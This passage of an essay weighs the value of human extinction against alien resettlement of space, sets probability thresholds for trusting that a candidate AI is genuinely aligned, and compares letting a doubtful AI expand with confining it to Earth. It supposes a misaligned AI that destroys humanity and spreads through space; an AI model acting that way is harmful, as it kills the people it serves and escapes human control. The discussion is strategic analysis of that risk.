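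*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* makes a stronger case for this objection. It estimates that other civilizations would take about 84%, or more conservatively 64%, of the resources we left behind. These figures rely on a form of evidential reasoning in which we count the effects of our exact copies' choices along with our own. Suppose there is a two in three chance that the universe is nearly empty and contains one copy of us, and a one in three chance that it is crowded and contains ten. If we weight each possibility by its number of copies, the crowded universe gets five-sixths of the weight. The actual estimate also accounts for each copy having less space in a crowded universe. A purely causal decision theorist ignores the copies, so for her the claim that others would take most of our resources is mostly wrong.

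A companion post, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, assumes that aliens would use resources about 90% as well as we would, so they would recover roughly 75% of the value of an average human future, counting futures in which alignment fails. If half of the civilizations that spread through space have aligned AI and the rest produce nothing of value, extinction is worth about 0.375. An alignment attempt with a 50% risk of extinction is then worth about 0.69, up from 0.5, and we would need to be 69% sure that a candidate is genuine, up from 47%. With a 10% risk of extinction, we would need to be more than 98% sure.

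The higher thresholds apply only if a failed attempt leaves the galaxies free for aliens. If the attempt produces an expansionist AI that is worth nothing, the aliens lose the space anyway, and the threshold returns to 47%. The companion post gives some reasons why an AI from a failed attempt might not spread. Destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and surviving afterward, so the first AI capable of killing everyone might not outlive us. Developers may also train AIs not to care about their own survival or the distant future.

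There may be no aliens to displace. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that our failure to see aliens is puzzling only if we are overconfident about the quantities that determine how common civilizations are. Once we allow for how uncertain these are, there is a large probability of little or no alien life. That would bring the value of extinction back toward zero for anyone who goes by the probabilities alone. It is less of a problem for the evidential argument, in which crowded universes can still get more weight even if an empty one is likely. Aliens might also use the galaxies badly, in which case displacing them would lose little.

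The companion post also uses "Plan B" for work on what happens if alignment fails. One of its aims is to keep a misaligned AI from spreading through space, whereas Christiano's plan B is to choose an unaligned AI whose spread we would welcome. If we had to choose between letting a doubtful AI expand and confining it to Earth, letting it expand would be worth 0.1 + 0.85*p*, where *p* is the chance that it is genuine. Confining it would be worth about 0.375 if aliens then settled the rest of space, so we should let it expand only if *p* is above about 32%. An AI that had passed both tests in the earlier example would have a 24% chance of being genuine, so on these numbers we should confine it.
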